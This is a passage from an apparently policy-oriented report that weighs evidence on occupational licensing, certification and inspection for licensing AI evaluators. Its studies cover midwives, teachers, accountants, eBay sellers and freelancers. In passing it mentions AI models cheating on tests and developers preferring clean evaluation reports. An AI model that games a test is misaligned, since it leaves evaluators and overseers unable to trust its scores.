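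| Teachers, testing | No state test to a compulsory one | Teachers' own education | No difference |
| Teachers, all entry rules | Looser to stricter licensing | Selectivity of teachers' colleges | Weakest entrants improved |
| Home services | Looser to stricter licensing | Star ratings and repeat custom | No difference |

Midwives had the most room to improve, because many had never been taught to recognise a dangerous birth before the law required some training. Dentists in lenient states had already passed an examination, so a stricter one could add only a little. Anderson and colleagues describe two studies that fit this pattern, both of restrictions on nurses who already held licences. Requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision had no effect on birth weight or injuries to babies, and barring nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs had no effect on infant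 deaths.

A modern study of midwives shows that the effect of a licence also depends on what the law previously allowed. Kiser examined births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began licensing midwives who are not nurses. Licensing gave mothers more choice of attendant, and home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent. Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. The mothers who responded most to licensing were college-educated or had low-risk pregnancies, so they were in much less danger than a typical midwife's patient in 1910.

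Training also has to address the cause of the harm. Midwives learned to keep clean and to call a doctor when a birth went wrong, and deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8 per cent. According to NCTQ, an American group that studies teacher quality, rules about academic courses had the strongest link with quality among teachers, while age limits, fees and oaths of allegiance had little or none. A strict licensing law can consist largely of requirements with little or no link to quality. The strictness score for home services, for example, correlated very closely with fees and hardly at all with education.

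A licence adds less where buyers can already judge sellers. On the home services website, the typical quote came from someone with four reviews and an average of 4.9 stars. This helps explain why customers ignored the badge, and ratings that high left little room for stricter rules to raise them. A licence could add more for an expectant mother in 1910, who had only her neighbours' advice and could not see the bacteria on anyone's hands.

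The choice of outcome may matter most. Suppose that looser rules doubled the share of home repairs with a serious hidden fault, from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. That would add about 1,225 faulty repairs among the 122,530 completed jobs in the ratings data. If each fault had a one in twenty chance of being discovered each year, only about five of those customers would discover one within a month, when they might still be writing a review. The ratings would look the same under both sets of rules. Deaths in childbirth were also rare, at fewer than one birth in 100, but officials counted them whether or not the family had been satisfied with the midwife.

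### What carries over to AI evaluation

None of these occupations closely matches AI evaluation. Testing for dangerous capabilities resembles midwifery before licensing because it has no existing licence, the possible harm is severe, and the client can see little of the work. The null results for dentists and tradespeople are therefore weak evidence that a first licence for AI evaluators would have no effect.

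The home services study is least informative about evaluators whose clients cannot tell what the evaluator missed. Home inspectors, who also advertise on the website, are an example. A buyer pays an inspector to look for faults in a house before the sale, much as a developer might hire someone to test a model before release. The buyer can tell whether the inspector was punctual and wrote a clear report, but may give five stars without knowing that the inspector missed a crack in the foundations. An AI company's satisfaction with its evaluator would be no better as a measure of quality, and it could be worse if the company had hoped the evaluator would find no problems.

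The null result applies more to the parts of an evaluation that a client can check. A company can judge whether a compliance auditor met the deadline, answered questions and covered every clause of the law. Clients can reward or punish auditors for these things without a licensing system, so stricter entry rules would probably raise the price of an audit more than its quality.

AI evaluation differs from midwifery in how much reliable knowledge there is to teach. By 1900 doctors understood how puerperal fever spread and how to prevent it, so a county nurse could teach midwives the essentials quickly. Nobody has an equally reliable method for finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. If a state licensed evaluators based on their knowledge of today's methods, it might license people who were well trained in techniques that do not work.

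Some mistakes in AI evaluation are nevertheless well understood, such as accepting a test score without checking whether the model cheated, or guessing job applicants' race from their names. A short compulsory course could cover these, much as South Carolina's instruction covered what midwives should not do. The midwifery results suggest that such training could help considerably, even without a difficult examination. It would mostly help evaluators who know little, and would do very little for a specialist at METR who already checks for cheating.

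Even a well-designed licence would need enforcement. Midwifery laws made little measurable difference in the countryside, where officials enforced them less. A regulator that missed as much as New York City's did would probably not notice an unlicensed evaluator or a careless licensed one.

The studies of dentists and teachers would become more relevant once a licence existed. Licence-holders might then propose a harder examination or a longer apprenticeship, and such changes have a poor record of improving quality. The teacher research suggests judging each new requirement by what it covers and whether it removes the weakest candidates, because a more demanding process often neither covers the relevant material nor removes those candidates.

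It would also be hard to tell whether the licence was working. Anderson and colleagues could measure the effect of the midwifery laws a century later because clerks had recorded deaths by cause. There is no such record of the faults that AI evaluators miss. A state that began licensing evaluators in 2029 could know by 2035 how many had passed the test and what they charged, but not whether they were missing fewer faults.

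## What does licensing do to prices, pay and entry?

The drawbacks of licensing are easier to measure than its benefits. Most American studies find that licensed workers earn more and that fewer people enter their occupations. Researchers dispute the size of both effects, and two studies that followed state laws over decades found little or no loss of workers. In accountancy, the licensed profession closest to AI evaluation, states added a year of study to the entry requirements, saw no measurable improvement in quality, and have begun to relax the requirement.

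### Pay

According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, 22.3 per cent of employed Americans held an occupational licence in 2016, compared with 4.5 per cent of workers in the 1950s.

In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger used a specially designed national survey and found that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without a licence. The gain from government certification was much smaller. This makes sense if part of the licence premium comes from keeping competitors out, because people without certification can still work. Kleiner's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017) recommends certification because it informs buyers with less of a monopoly effect.

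The 18 per cent figure may be too high, since people who obtain licences may also be more able or more ambitious. Samuel Dodini reduced this problem by comparing the same occupation on two sides of a state border, where only one state requires a licence. He found a pay premium of about 8 per cent, according to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*. Eight per cent of METR's advertised researcher salary would be $20,000 to $36,000 a year.

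Licensing one occupation can lower pay in others. Dodini (2024) gives the example of a worker who could be either a waiter or a barber. If only barbers need a licence, restaurants can pay waiters less because it is harder for them to leave and become barbers. When the share of licensed workers with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher, earnings across all occupations were 1.6 to 2.3 per cent lower. This would probably matter little for AI evaluators, because anyone the licence kept out could apply to AI companies, which hire from a far larger market.

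### Prices

Customers usually pay at least part of the premium that licensed workers earn. Where licensing was stricter, prices were 14 to 16 per cent higher in dentistry and about 3 per cent higher in home services.

Prices can also rise when the law divides work between two licensed groups. Nurse practitioners are nurses with extra training to diagnose and treat many patients, but some states let only doctors prescribe certain drugs. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Morris Kleiner, Allison Marier, Kyoung Won Park and Coady Wing, used insurance claims to show that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. Nurse practitioners worked fewer hours and earned less under those rules, while doctors earned more.

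AI evaluation could be divided in a similar way. Specialist groups working as subcontractors under the FRONTIER Act would keep their work, but if there were few licensed IVOs, an IVO could take a large share of the fee for a test that a subcontractor had done.

### Entry

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. They counted an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half of its workers there reported holding a licence. The lower figure comes from comparing whole states, and the higher one from comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which should have similar economies but may have different licensing rules.

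The border comparison can overstate how much licensing reduces the number of workers, because people can cross the border to work. Suppose two neighbouring counties each have 100 barbers, and a new licence in one drives ten of them to the other. The counties now have 90 and 110 barbers, so the licensed county has 18 per cent fewer than its neighbour, although it has lost only 10 per cent and the region has lost none. The border sample was also limited to counties in 17 places. But the estimates barely changed when Blair and Chung used a different source to identify licensed occupations, and they were slightly larger in 2016 and 2017.

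Licensing deters some groups more than others. Blair and Chung found clear losses of white workers and weaker evidence of losses of black workers, though they had far less data on black workers. *Occupational licensing as a barrier to entry for immigrants* (Boesch, Lim and Nunn, 2023) found that licensing reduced the number of foreign-born workers in an occupation by nearly 20 per cent. A licence that did not recognise foreign qualifications could be especially harmful in AI, where employers recruit from all over the world.

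### Are customers and workers better off?

A smaller workforce may be an improvement if the people who left were incompetent. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) tried to estimate the overall gain or loss from licensing. They had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred the value of licensing from how workers and customers behaved.

They started with a government survey that asked workers from 2015 to 2018 whether they held a licence, and calculated the licensed share of each occupation in each state. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin doesn't. Their comparison allowed for lasting differences between states, as the midwifery study did, and also for differences between occupations.

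By this measure, licensing all workers in an occupation rather than none raised hourly wages by 15 per cent and weekly hours by 3 per cent, and reduced employment by 29 per cent. It also delayed young workers' entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years.

Kleiner and Soltas infer workers' loss from the fall in employment. If higher pay had made up for the burden of qualifying, at least as many people would have wanted the job as before. Employment fell, so it evidently hadn't. To estimate the size of the loss, they assumed, based on earlier research, that employment drops by 3 per cent when an occupation becomes 1 per cent less attractive. Their welfare figures imply a fall in employment of about 24 per cent, slightly less than the headline estimate. Dividing that by three puts workers' loss at about 8 per cent of the occupation's surplus.

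The effect on customers is inferred from their spending. Kleiner and Soltas assumed that if the price of a service rose by 1 per cent and the service was no better, customers would buy 3 per cent less of it, so their total spending would fall by about 2 per cent. If the service improved enough to justify the higher price, spending would not fall. The welfare figures imply that spending fell by about 6 per cent, so the price must have risen by about 3 per cent more than the value customers put on the improvement. Wages, which stand in for the price, rose by 15 per cent, so customers must have thought the service about 12 per cent better. That improvement offset about 80 per cent of the price rise.

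After the model allows for changes in working hours, the remaining 3 per cent becomes a loss to customers of about 3.5 per cent of the surplus. Adding the workers' loss brings the total loss to 12 per cent.

That total is uncertain. The estimated loss to customers is small enough to be due to chance, and other plausible assumptions about how readily workers change occupations and customers change what they buy give total losses of 8 to 22 per cent. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the estimated fall in employment also shrank to about 8 per cent and could have been due to chance.

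The estimate also applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians. Customers seem to value licensing more in occupations that most states license. Kleiner and Soltas extended that pattern to occupations that every state licenses, and estimated that a licence makes the work worth about 50 per cent more to customers, enough for licensing to be beneficial overall. The same pattern suggests almost no gain in occupations that no state licenses. No state licenses AI evaluators today, but the occupation is too new for that to be much evidence about whether a licence would be useful.

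The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. To cancel the average loss, each year of required training would have to bring outsiders a benefit equal to about 9 per cent of the value of the work. Kleiner and Soltas reasonably consider this implausible for most of the occupations they studied, since a bad barber, for example, rarely harms anyone but the customer. It is easy to imagine a benefit of that size from training people who test whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen.

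The method would also work poorly for AI evaluation because it assumes that customers know what is good for them. A developer's spending may instead reflect how much it wants a clean report. Where the law requires audits, spending would rise with the fee even if the audits were no better.

### The contrary evidence

The sociologist Beth Redbird disputes that licensing raises pay or reduces entry. *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages* (Redbird, 2017) summarises her study of more than 4.5 million workers in about 500 occupations over 30 years. She searched state statutes and administrative codes for licensing laws, then followed wages in the years after each law passed. Typical weekly pay fell by between 0.19 and 1.23 per cent, which is close to no change, and still showed no lasting rise after 20 years. The number of workers in a newly licensed occupation grew by more than 7 per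 cent on average, and the shares of women and black workers rose slightly.

Redbird explains this by noting that unlicensed occupations have barriers too. Without a standard way to prove their competence, newcomers may need personal connections to get work. A licence gives them a published list of steps and a credential that employers recognise, and colleges set up courses to prepare them for it. AI evaluation has much the same problem, because it has no standard training route and the best-known employers are small. A licence could conceivably bring in people who now don't know how to start.

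Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) objected in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"* that the original study's sample, though large, contained only a handful of workers for each occupation in each state and year. The sample also left out the self-employed, including many doctors and dentists. In addition, the original study treated everyone in an occupation with a licensing law as licensed, although most engineers and many accountants can work without a licence.

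These objections are stronger against the wage result than the entry result. Mixing unlicensed people in with licensed ones would hide a pay premium, but it wouldn't turn a fall in employment into a rise of 7 per cent. Deyo and colleagues separately objected that the employment analysis included no occupations that had never been licensed. Comparing states that passed a law early with states that passed it later can partly make up for that, as long as the early states were not already growing faster.

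*The Impact of Occupational Licensing on Earnings and Employment* (Carollo, 2020), which also followed state laws over time, supports Redbird on entry but not on pay. It recorded every state-level change for more than 200 licensed occupations. Twenty-five years after a typical law, earnings were 4 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been without it. Employment was unchanged or slightly higher, and the results rule out an average fall of more than 5 per cent.

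| Study | What it compared | Pay | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Krueger | Licensed and unlicensed people | 18 per cent higher | Not estimated |
| Blair and Chung | States, and counties along state borders | Not estimated | 17 to 27 per cent lower |
| Kleiner and Soltas | The same occupations in different states | 15 per cent higher | 29 per cent lower |
| Redbird | Occupations before and after a law | No lasting change | 7 per cent higher |
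| Carollo | Occupations before and after a law | 4 to 7 per cent higher after 25 years | Flat or slightly higher |

The studies that found large losses of workers compared places at roughly the same time, while those that found none followed places as their laws changed. The second method is usually better, because states with and without a licence may differ in ways that surveys don't record. The evidence that licensing raises pay is stronger. Most estimates of the increase are between 6 and 15 per cent, according to Blair and Chung, and the newer ones, which use better data, tend to be at the lower end.

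Carollo also found that employment fell much more than average in occupations with little potential for serious harm. But where a licence could plausibly protect customers, both earnings and employment rose, perhaps because customers became more willing to buy. Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities has the potential for serious harm, but earnings and employment would rise similarly only if the licence gave people a good reason to trust the tests.

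### Accountancy's fifth year

Like an AI auditor, an accountant who audits a company's books is paid by the client and writes for investors and lenders who cannot check the work. American accountants had long needed a degree and an examination when Florida began requiring 150 credit hours from new certified public accountants in 1983. A bachelor's degree usually takes about 120 hours, so the rule in effect added a fifth year at university. The other states gradually followed, and economists have studied this rule more closely than any other requirement for accountants.

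States adopted the rule at different times, so John Barrios could compare candidates in states with and without it. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), he found that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession and kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under the rule had no better careers, by several measures, than those who had qualified without it.

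Andrew Sutherland, Matthias Uckert and Felix Vetter found in a 2024 article that the rule requiring a fifth year of study reduced the number of minority entrants by about a quarter, a considerably larger fall than among other candidates. A fifth year costs students tuition and a year's pay, which is a bigger obstacle for those with little family money, however able they are.

States started to relax the 150-hour rule when firms could not find enough accountants. In January 2025 Ohio passed a law that lets candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the examination. Many other states have passed similar laws since. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had long supported the rule, also accepted an alternative.

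The rule was a poor substitute for a test of skill because it measured time at university and often let students choose the subjects. A similar requirement for AI evaluators, such as a master's degree in computer science, would be easy to administer but would exclude some of the best candidates. It could also remain in force long after it became outdated. Florida's rule was more than 40 years old when Ohio changed its own, and AI evaluation methods can become obsolete within a year or two.

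### Who sets the standard

People already in an occupation usually have a large say in who else may join. The law requires about half of California's licensing boards to have a majority of members from the profession they regulate, according to the Mercatus Center. One good reason for this is that a board of outsiders might not recognize competent work, but board members from the profession may also profit from keeping newcomers out.

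The best-known example is a dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina. Six of the state dental board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When beauticians and other non-dentists began offering whitening at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices rather than harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a state board controlled by active members of the trade is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

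Practitioners can also influence whether their occupation is licensed at all. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that a state was significantly more likely to regulate an occupation once its practitioners had formed a state association. Before 1940, rules also appeared earlier where existing workers probably faced more competition. But the paper concluded that the public interest also played a part, so practitioners' support for a licence does not show that it is a bad idea.

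Grandfathering helps explain that support, because only future competitors have to meet the new standard. Deyo and colleagues describe Suyoun Han and Morris Kleiner's study of 13 occupations over 75 years, in which licensing was associated with higher pay for grandfathered workers. These workers benefit from reduced competition without paying for the training.

Grandfathering existing AI evaluators would prevent a sudden shortage when the law took effect. It would also license the careless ones, and clients who wanted a clean report could keep hiring them. Requiring everyone to requalify after a few years would reduce this problem, though the weakest evaluators would have the most reason to oppose it.

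Neither California's law nor the federal proposals would put a board of practitioners in charge, but officials would still need advice from existing evaluators and AI companies. An AI company might prefer a standard that a large, accommodating audit firm could meet more easily than a small group of sceptical researchers could.

### An imagined pool of 500 evaluators

There is no agreed count of AI evaluators, so suppose there are 500. If licensing reduced their number by 17 to 27 per cent, as Blair and Chung estimate for other occupations, there would be 85 to 135 fewer. This illustrates scale and is not a forecast, because the estimates come from much larger and older occupations.

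With grandfathering, the number of evaluators would fall slowly. Suppose that a tenth of a pool of 500 evaluators leaves each year and that 50 newcomers normally replace them. If the licence cut the number of newcomers by 17 to 27 per cent, the pool would shrink to about 445 to 465 after five years. A regulator that checked after one year would see hardly any change.

The loss could be larger than Blair and Chung's range because evaluators who didn't want a licence could take well-paid jobs at AI companies instead. Kleiner and Soltas divided workers into four groups by how often similar people changed occupation. Licensing made almost no difference to employment in the two least mobile groups, but reduced it by 51 per cent in the most mobile. If AI evaluators responded like that group, about 245 of the 500 would remain.

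Averages are also less informative in a field of narrow specialists. If ten of the 500 could test a model's knowledge of a particular class of pathogen, a proportionate loss would remove two or three of them. If the remaining seven or eight all worked for one organisation, a developer with a conflict of interest with that organisation would have nobody to hire for the test.

The loss could be smaller if the licence were easy to obtain. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that a typical licence takes more than a year of a worker's time. A two-week course would cost someone earning $300,000 a year about $12,000 in lost pay, which would probably drive few people out of the field. If the requirement applied only to organisations, as in the federal proposals, an individual could join a licensed one without taking a test.

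Laws that require audits would also raise demand for evaluators and their pay, which would attract more people to the field. Suppose such a law would increase the number of evaluators from 500 to 800 if anyone could do the work. A licence that cut this by 17 to 27 per cent would leave 584 to 664 evaluators, still more than the original 500. But developers would need enough audits to occupy 800 evaluators, so fees would rise and some audits would be late or rushed.

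## Does voluntary certification tell buyers who is good?

Certification lets people without the certificate keep working, so it avoids most of the drawbacks of licensing. It is useful only if certified people are better than the rest and buyers notice the certificate. The main evidence comes from American schoolteachers, online freelancers, eBay sellers and companies that grade sports cards. Certificates carried some information in all of these markets, but buyers often learned little about how a certified person compared with someone who had never applied.

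### Teachers who chose to be tested

The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, an American non-profit founded in 1987, certifies experienced teachers who volunteer for its assessment. Candidates send in videos of their lessons and written comments on pupils' work, and complete written exercises on their subject and how to teach it. The board combines the marks into a score between 87 and 437, with 275 needed to pass. As of 2006, 42 states offered teachers financial rewards for the certificate, according to Education Week (2008).

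Certified teachers might get good results because schools give them good pupils. *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness* (Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem with an experiment in Los Angeles. The researchers found 99 pairs of primary school teachers. The teachers in each pair taught the same grade in the same school and had similar experience, but only one had applied to the board. The principal drew up two class lists for each pair, and the researchers assigned them to the two teachers at random.

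Pupils of certified teachers did no better than pupils of teachers who had never applied for certification, according to *Certification, Teacher Effectiveness, and Student Learning in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. Pupils of teachers who had applied and failed did no worse than pupils of those who had never applied. But pupils of certified teachers outscored pupils of failed applicants by 0.22 standard deviations in maths and 0.19 in language. A gap of 0.22 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

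These results can all be true. Suppose certified teachers were 0.11 better than teachers who never applied, and failed applicants were 0.11 worse. With only 99 pairs, either gap could be mistaken for chance, while the gap between certified and failed applicants was large enough to detect. Consistent with this explanation, pupils of high-scoring applicants outperformed the comparison classes, and pupils of low-scoring applicants fell behind them. A principal would therefore have learned more from an applicant's score than from a pass or fail.

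The assessment therefore distinguished stronger applicants from weaker ones, but it was little help in choosing between a certified teacher and one who had never applied. Buyers can treat the absence of a certificate as a bad sign only if most good people apply, and in 2004 only 1,129 of the more than 37,000 teachers in Los Angeles, about 3 per cent, held the certificate. A new certificate for AI evaluators would have the same problem in its early years, because researchers at a well-known group like METR might see no reason to apply.

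The researchers calculated how much pupils in each teacher's earlier classes had improved, and this strongly predicted which class in a pair would do better. They suggested combining such records with the board's scores, but AI evaluators have no comparable record.

In *Can Teacher Quality Be Effectively Assessed?*, Goldhaber and Anthony (2007) used records of primary school pupils in North Carolina to study whether the assessment also made teachers better. They found that the board picked out the more effective applicants, and that certified teachers were generally more effective than teachers who never applied. But they found no evidence that going through the process improved anyone's teaching. The early courses for midwives, by contrast, may have taught them to do better without doing much to show which ones were good.

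Reviews of the wider research found limited evidence that certified teachers are more effective. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal body that grades education research, accepted only five of 38 studies of the certificate. Those five showed mixed effects in maths and no discernible effect in English, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Is National Board Certification Worth the Investment?* (2018). Education Week's *Board-Certified Teachers More Effective, New Studies Affirm* (2015) described two studies that found "fairly small" benefits. Certified teachers are probably slightly better than average, but a parent would be unwise to choose a school because its teachers are certified.

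Candidates who fail may retake parts of the assessment, which makes the certificate a weaker sign of quality. The Thomas B. Fordham Institute's *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness* reports research in Washington State which found that teachers who passed after an initial failure were less effective than those who passed first time. Except in middle school maths, there was no evidence that teachers who passed after failing were better than uncertified ones. Candidates would like it less, but a certificate that showed the number of attempts would be more useful to buyers.

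Evidence about a certificate also takes a long time to produce. The Los Angeles results came out 21 years after the board's founding. The board introduced a redesigned assessment in 2014. The Institute of Education Sciences' *National Board Certification Efficacy Study* (2017) describes a four-year grant of almost $3 million to test whether teachers certified under the new version outperform others, which it says no study had yet done. If an AI evaluation certificate changed its syllabus every two years, each version would be replaced before a four-year study of it could finish.

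### Freelancers without a track record

A certificate should matter most when buyers know little else about a seller. *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2024) tests this on a large website where employers hire freelancers, usually from another country, for work such as programming and translation. The site offered more than 300 multiple-choice tests, and freelancers who passed one could display a certificate with their score and their rank among all test-takers. The site did not show failures, and freelancers could retake a failed test after one to six months.

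The researchers followed 46,791 freelancers over nine years and compared what each one earned in the 14 days before gaining a certificate with what they earned in the 14 days after. People's skills change little in four weeks, so a rise in earnings would mostly reflect a change in what employers thought of them.

Freelancers' earnings rose by 8.9 per cent, or about $8 on a typical fortnight's $89. Nearly all the gain came from better-paid projects, as the average project's value rose by 9.7 per cent, or about $30. Freelancers won only about one extra project for every 63 certificates. Some may have looked harder for work when they took a test, which would exaggerate the benefit. But a comparison with similar freelancers who took no test also found a clear rise in project value and a tiny rise in the number of projects.

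The benefit depended on what employers could already see about a freelancer. For people near the start of their careers, a certificate raised project value by up to one and a half times the average increase, and the effect shrank as their work history grew. Each extra certificate added less, with no detectable gain after the twelfth. Only freelancers with high scores seemed to benefit. Those who had completed a job or two but had no long record gained the most, and their income rose by almost 15 per cent.

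People looking for their first job gained little, probably because a multiple-choice test cannot show whether someone is reliable or easy to work with. Kässi and Lehdonvirta contrast this with an experiment in which the economist Amanda Pallais hired inexperienced freelancers at random and posted feedback on their work. Those freelancers later earned considerably more than those who received no feedback.

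Customers on the American home services website had reviews to go by and ignored the licence badge, whereas employers hiring freelancers paid extra for those with certificates. The badge showed only that a tradesperson held a licence, while the certificates showed how freelancers ranked.

A new AI evaluator may look like a freelancer with no history, especially if confidentiality agreements have kept all their previous work secret. On this evidence, a certificate might raise the evaluator's fee but would be unlikely to win them a first commission. A small paid trial, with a reference the evaluator could publish, would probably help more. The study found that employers paid certified freelancers more, but it did not measure whether those freelancers did better work.

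### How high to set the bar

In 2009 eBay made its badge for good sellers harder to get. The old "Powerseller" badge required steady sales and 98 per cent positive feedback. The new "Top Rated Seller" badge also required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales in the past year, and very few complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Suppose that a third of evaluators do work worth 150, a third do work worth 100 and a third do work worth 50, and that buyers can see only who has a certificate. If the top two groups are certified, buyers will pay 125 for a certified evaluator and 50 for an uncertified one. If the standard rises so that only the top group qualifies, those prices become 150 and 75. Nobody's work has changed, but the best and worst evaluators gain, while the middle group's price falls from 125 to 75.

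Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, looked for this pattern in about 400 of eBay's product categories. The new rules were the same everywhere, but the share of badged sellers who stood to lose the badge ranged from less than 10 per cent in some categories to as much as half in others. The researchers compared the categories where this share was higher with the rest. They measured each seller's quality by dividing positive reviews by all transactions, because unhappy customers often leave no review.

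As the example predicts, sellers who lost the badge received lower prices relative to others, while those who kept it and those who never had it received higher ones. For every extra 10 per cent of badged sellers who lost the badge, about 1.2 per cent more new sellers entered in the first three months. That increase faded after six months, but the new sellers' average quality stayed higher for the full year of the study.

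The theory also predicts more newcomers at both extremes of quality. There is good evidence that the top fifth of newcomers were better than before. The worst newcomers also seemed slightly worse, but that could have been chance. Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and won it back within three months clearly improved their service.

Hui and colleagues roughly estimate the benefit to buyers at about 2 per cent. Some of it may have come from the 20 per cent discount on eBay's fees and the higher place in search results that Top Rated Sellers also got, rather than from better information. A high bar does not suit every market. Xiang Hui said in the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) that a ride-hailing service might do better to lower its bar, since passengers need a competent driver rather than a brilliant one.

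For a routine compliance audit, as for a taxi ride, buyers need a competent provider more than they need the best one. If certification for these audits were very hard to get, the competent but unexceptional auditors who could do most of the work would lose income, and some would leave the field.

eBay could also rely on sales history in a way that a certifier of AI evaluators cannot. A busy seller might complete 100 transactions in a month, but an evaluator who finished five large studies a year would need 20 years. A certificate based on past work would therefore go to a few established groups, and newcomers, who need it most, could not get one.

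### Rival certifiers

Certifiers usually earn their money from the people they certify, so if several compete, each may be tempted to attract candidates by passing more of them. A little leniency could ruin a certificate, as the earlier adverse selection example shows. Ten competent evaluators do work worth $150,000 and will not work for less than $130,000 once they have paid for a certificate. Ten poor evaluators do work worth $50,000. Suppose a second certifier opens and passes three of the poor ones, and clients cannot tell its certificate from the original. The average certified evaluation is then worth about $127,000, which is less than the competent evaluators will accept, so they leave.

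The best-known study of rival certifiers found instead that competition brought more precise grading. The value of a collectible sports card depends on its condition, so collectors pay companies to grade their cards. Jin, Kato and List (2010), in *That's News to Me!*, ran field experiments with traders and found that grades from the first such company gave inexperienced traders new information, but experienced dealers learned little from them that they could not see for themselves. Later entrants used finer scales and graded more precisely than the first company.

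The expert dealers are probably the reason, because they can look at a card and see that its grade is too generous. A lenient grading company would soon get a bad reputation, and its grades would add less to a card's price. Chile's car inspectors, who became more lenient when competitors arrived, had no comparable experts judging their results.

Certifiers of AI evaluators would be in a position more like the car inspectors'. Several bodies already sell certificates to AI auditors, and clients can't easily tell which body's examination is harder. Published pass rates would help somewhat, though a low pass rate can also mean that the candidates were weak. It would be more useful for certifiers to publish serious mistakes by their certificate holders, but the holders would be paying for that scrutiny and could switch to a less strict certifier.

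### Certified workers beside licensed ones

Few studies compare certified workers directly with licensed ones. The clearest comparison of their pay is still Kleiner and Krueger's American survey, in which certification raised pay much less than a licence did. About 29 per cent of employees were licensed and 35 per cent were either licensed or certified by the government, so only about 6 per cent were certified but not licensed.

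Certified workers may earn less than licensed workers because they face more competition, or because customers don't think certificates mean much. Pay differences alone cannot show which explanation is right, and comparisons of the quality of certified and licensed workers are hard to find in both Europe and the United States.

One reason is that people often hold both credentials. Doctors in America need a licence to practise medicine, but most also obtain a voluntary certificate from one of 24 specialty boards, according to Education Next's *Defrocking the National Board*. The licence sets a minimum standard for all doctors, and the certificate shows which of them have advanced training in a field such as surgery. Workers who hold only a certificate make up less than 2.5 per cent of American full-time workers, according to the LMI Institute's *Why Certification-Attainment Matters for the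 US Workforce*. They may also differ from licensed workers in many other ways.

Medicine also shows that a licence doesn't remove the demand for certificates. If a state licensed AI evaluators through a general examination, a developer worried about pathogens would still want to know which evaluators understood biology.

### When a voluntary certificate becomes compulsory

A certificate can become compulsory in practice even if no law bans uncertified work. This often begins with rewards, such as the bonuses that states pay to certified teachers. Once most people have the certificate, lacking it becomes a handicap. On the freelancing website, a large majority of freelancers had taken one test meant to weed out people who were not serious about working. Kässi and Lehdonvirta called the test "near-mandatory" and left it out of their analysis. Such a certificate burdens newcomers but is of little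 use to employers, because almost every candidate has one.

Large buyers can then make certification an explicit requirement. A government official buying software can check a certificate in a minute but might need weeks to judge an evaluator's work, so the official may be tempted to require the certificate in the contract. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer whose evaluator lacks one. California's register will make such filtering easier because each auditor's public entry will list its certificates. Legislatures can go furthest, by accepting only certified auditors for the audits they require. Britain's planned certificate could also become mandatory in practice if government departments insisted on it.

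The costs of licensing then return in proportion to the number of buyers who insist on a certificate. In the example with ten competent and ten poor evaluators, voluntary certification creates a total surplus of 300, including 100 from the poor evaluators' cheap work. Suppose insurers require six of the ten clients who buy cheap evaluations to use a certified evaluator. The competent evaluators are already fully booked, so those six clients go without an evaluation and the surplus falls to 240. If every client must use a certified evaluator, it falls to 200, the same as under licensing.

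Making the certificate mandatory would also let the certifier charge more. While it is voluntary, the certifier can charge at most 40, because a competent evaluator wants 110 for the work and a client will pay no more than 150. A developer that cannot release a product without a certified evaluator's signature might pay several times that, and the certifier could raise its fee to take a share of the increase.

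The greatest harm from requiring a certificate may be the loss of good people who never applied for one. If Los Angeles had required the National Board's certificate in 2004, it would have had to replace nearly 36,000 teachers who, the experiment suggests, were about as good as the ones it kept. No district would do that, but in a small field a procurement rule could exclude a few dozen capable AI researchers without anyone noticing.

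Compulsion is sometimes worth these costs. If each poor evaluation did 25 of harm to outsiders, the insurers' demand would raise the total from 50 to 140 by preventing six harmful jobs. An insurer that pays for disasters also has a better reason to require a certificate than a trade association whose members hold it. And an insurer can drop a useless requirement when its policies come up for renewal, whereas states took far longer to relax the fifth year of study they required of accountants.

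Anyone who requires a certificate in a law or contract must decide which certificates count. Naming a single certifier gives it a monopoly, while accepting any certifier encourages evaluators to look for the easiest one. A buyer could also accept equivalent evidence, such as published evaluations that other experts have examined. That would let strong researchers who never took the test qualify, but the buyer would need someone able to judge their work, and buyers ask for certificates largely because they have no such person.

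## What does registration with inspection achieve among auditors?

When buyers cannot judge an evaluator's work, a regulator can do it for them by registering every practitioner and inspecting a sample of their work. The United States has supervised the auditors of public companies this way since 2003. These auditors, and the people who check factories for pollution or unsafe conditions, resemble AI evaluators more than midwives or eBay sellers do, because they sell reports on someone else, often the client. In these occupations, inspection and who pays for the reports seem to affect them more than a credential alone does.

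### Company auditors after 2002

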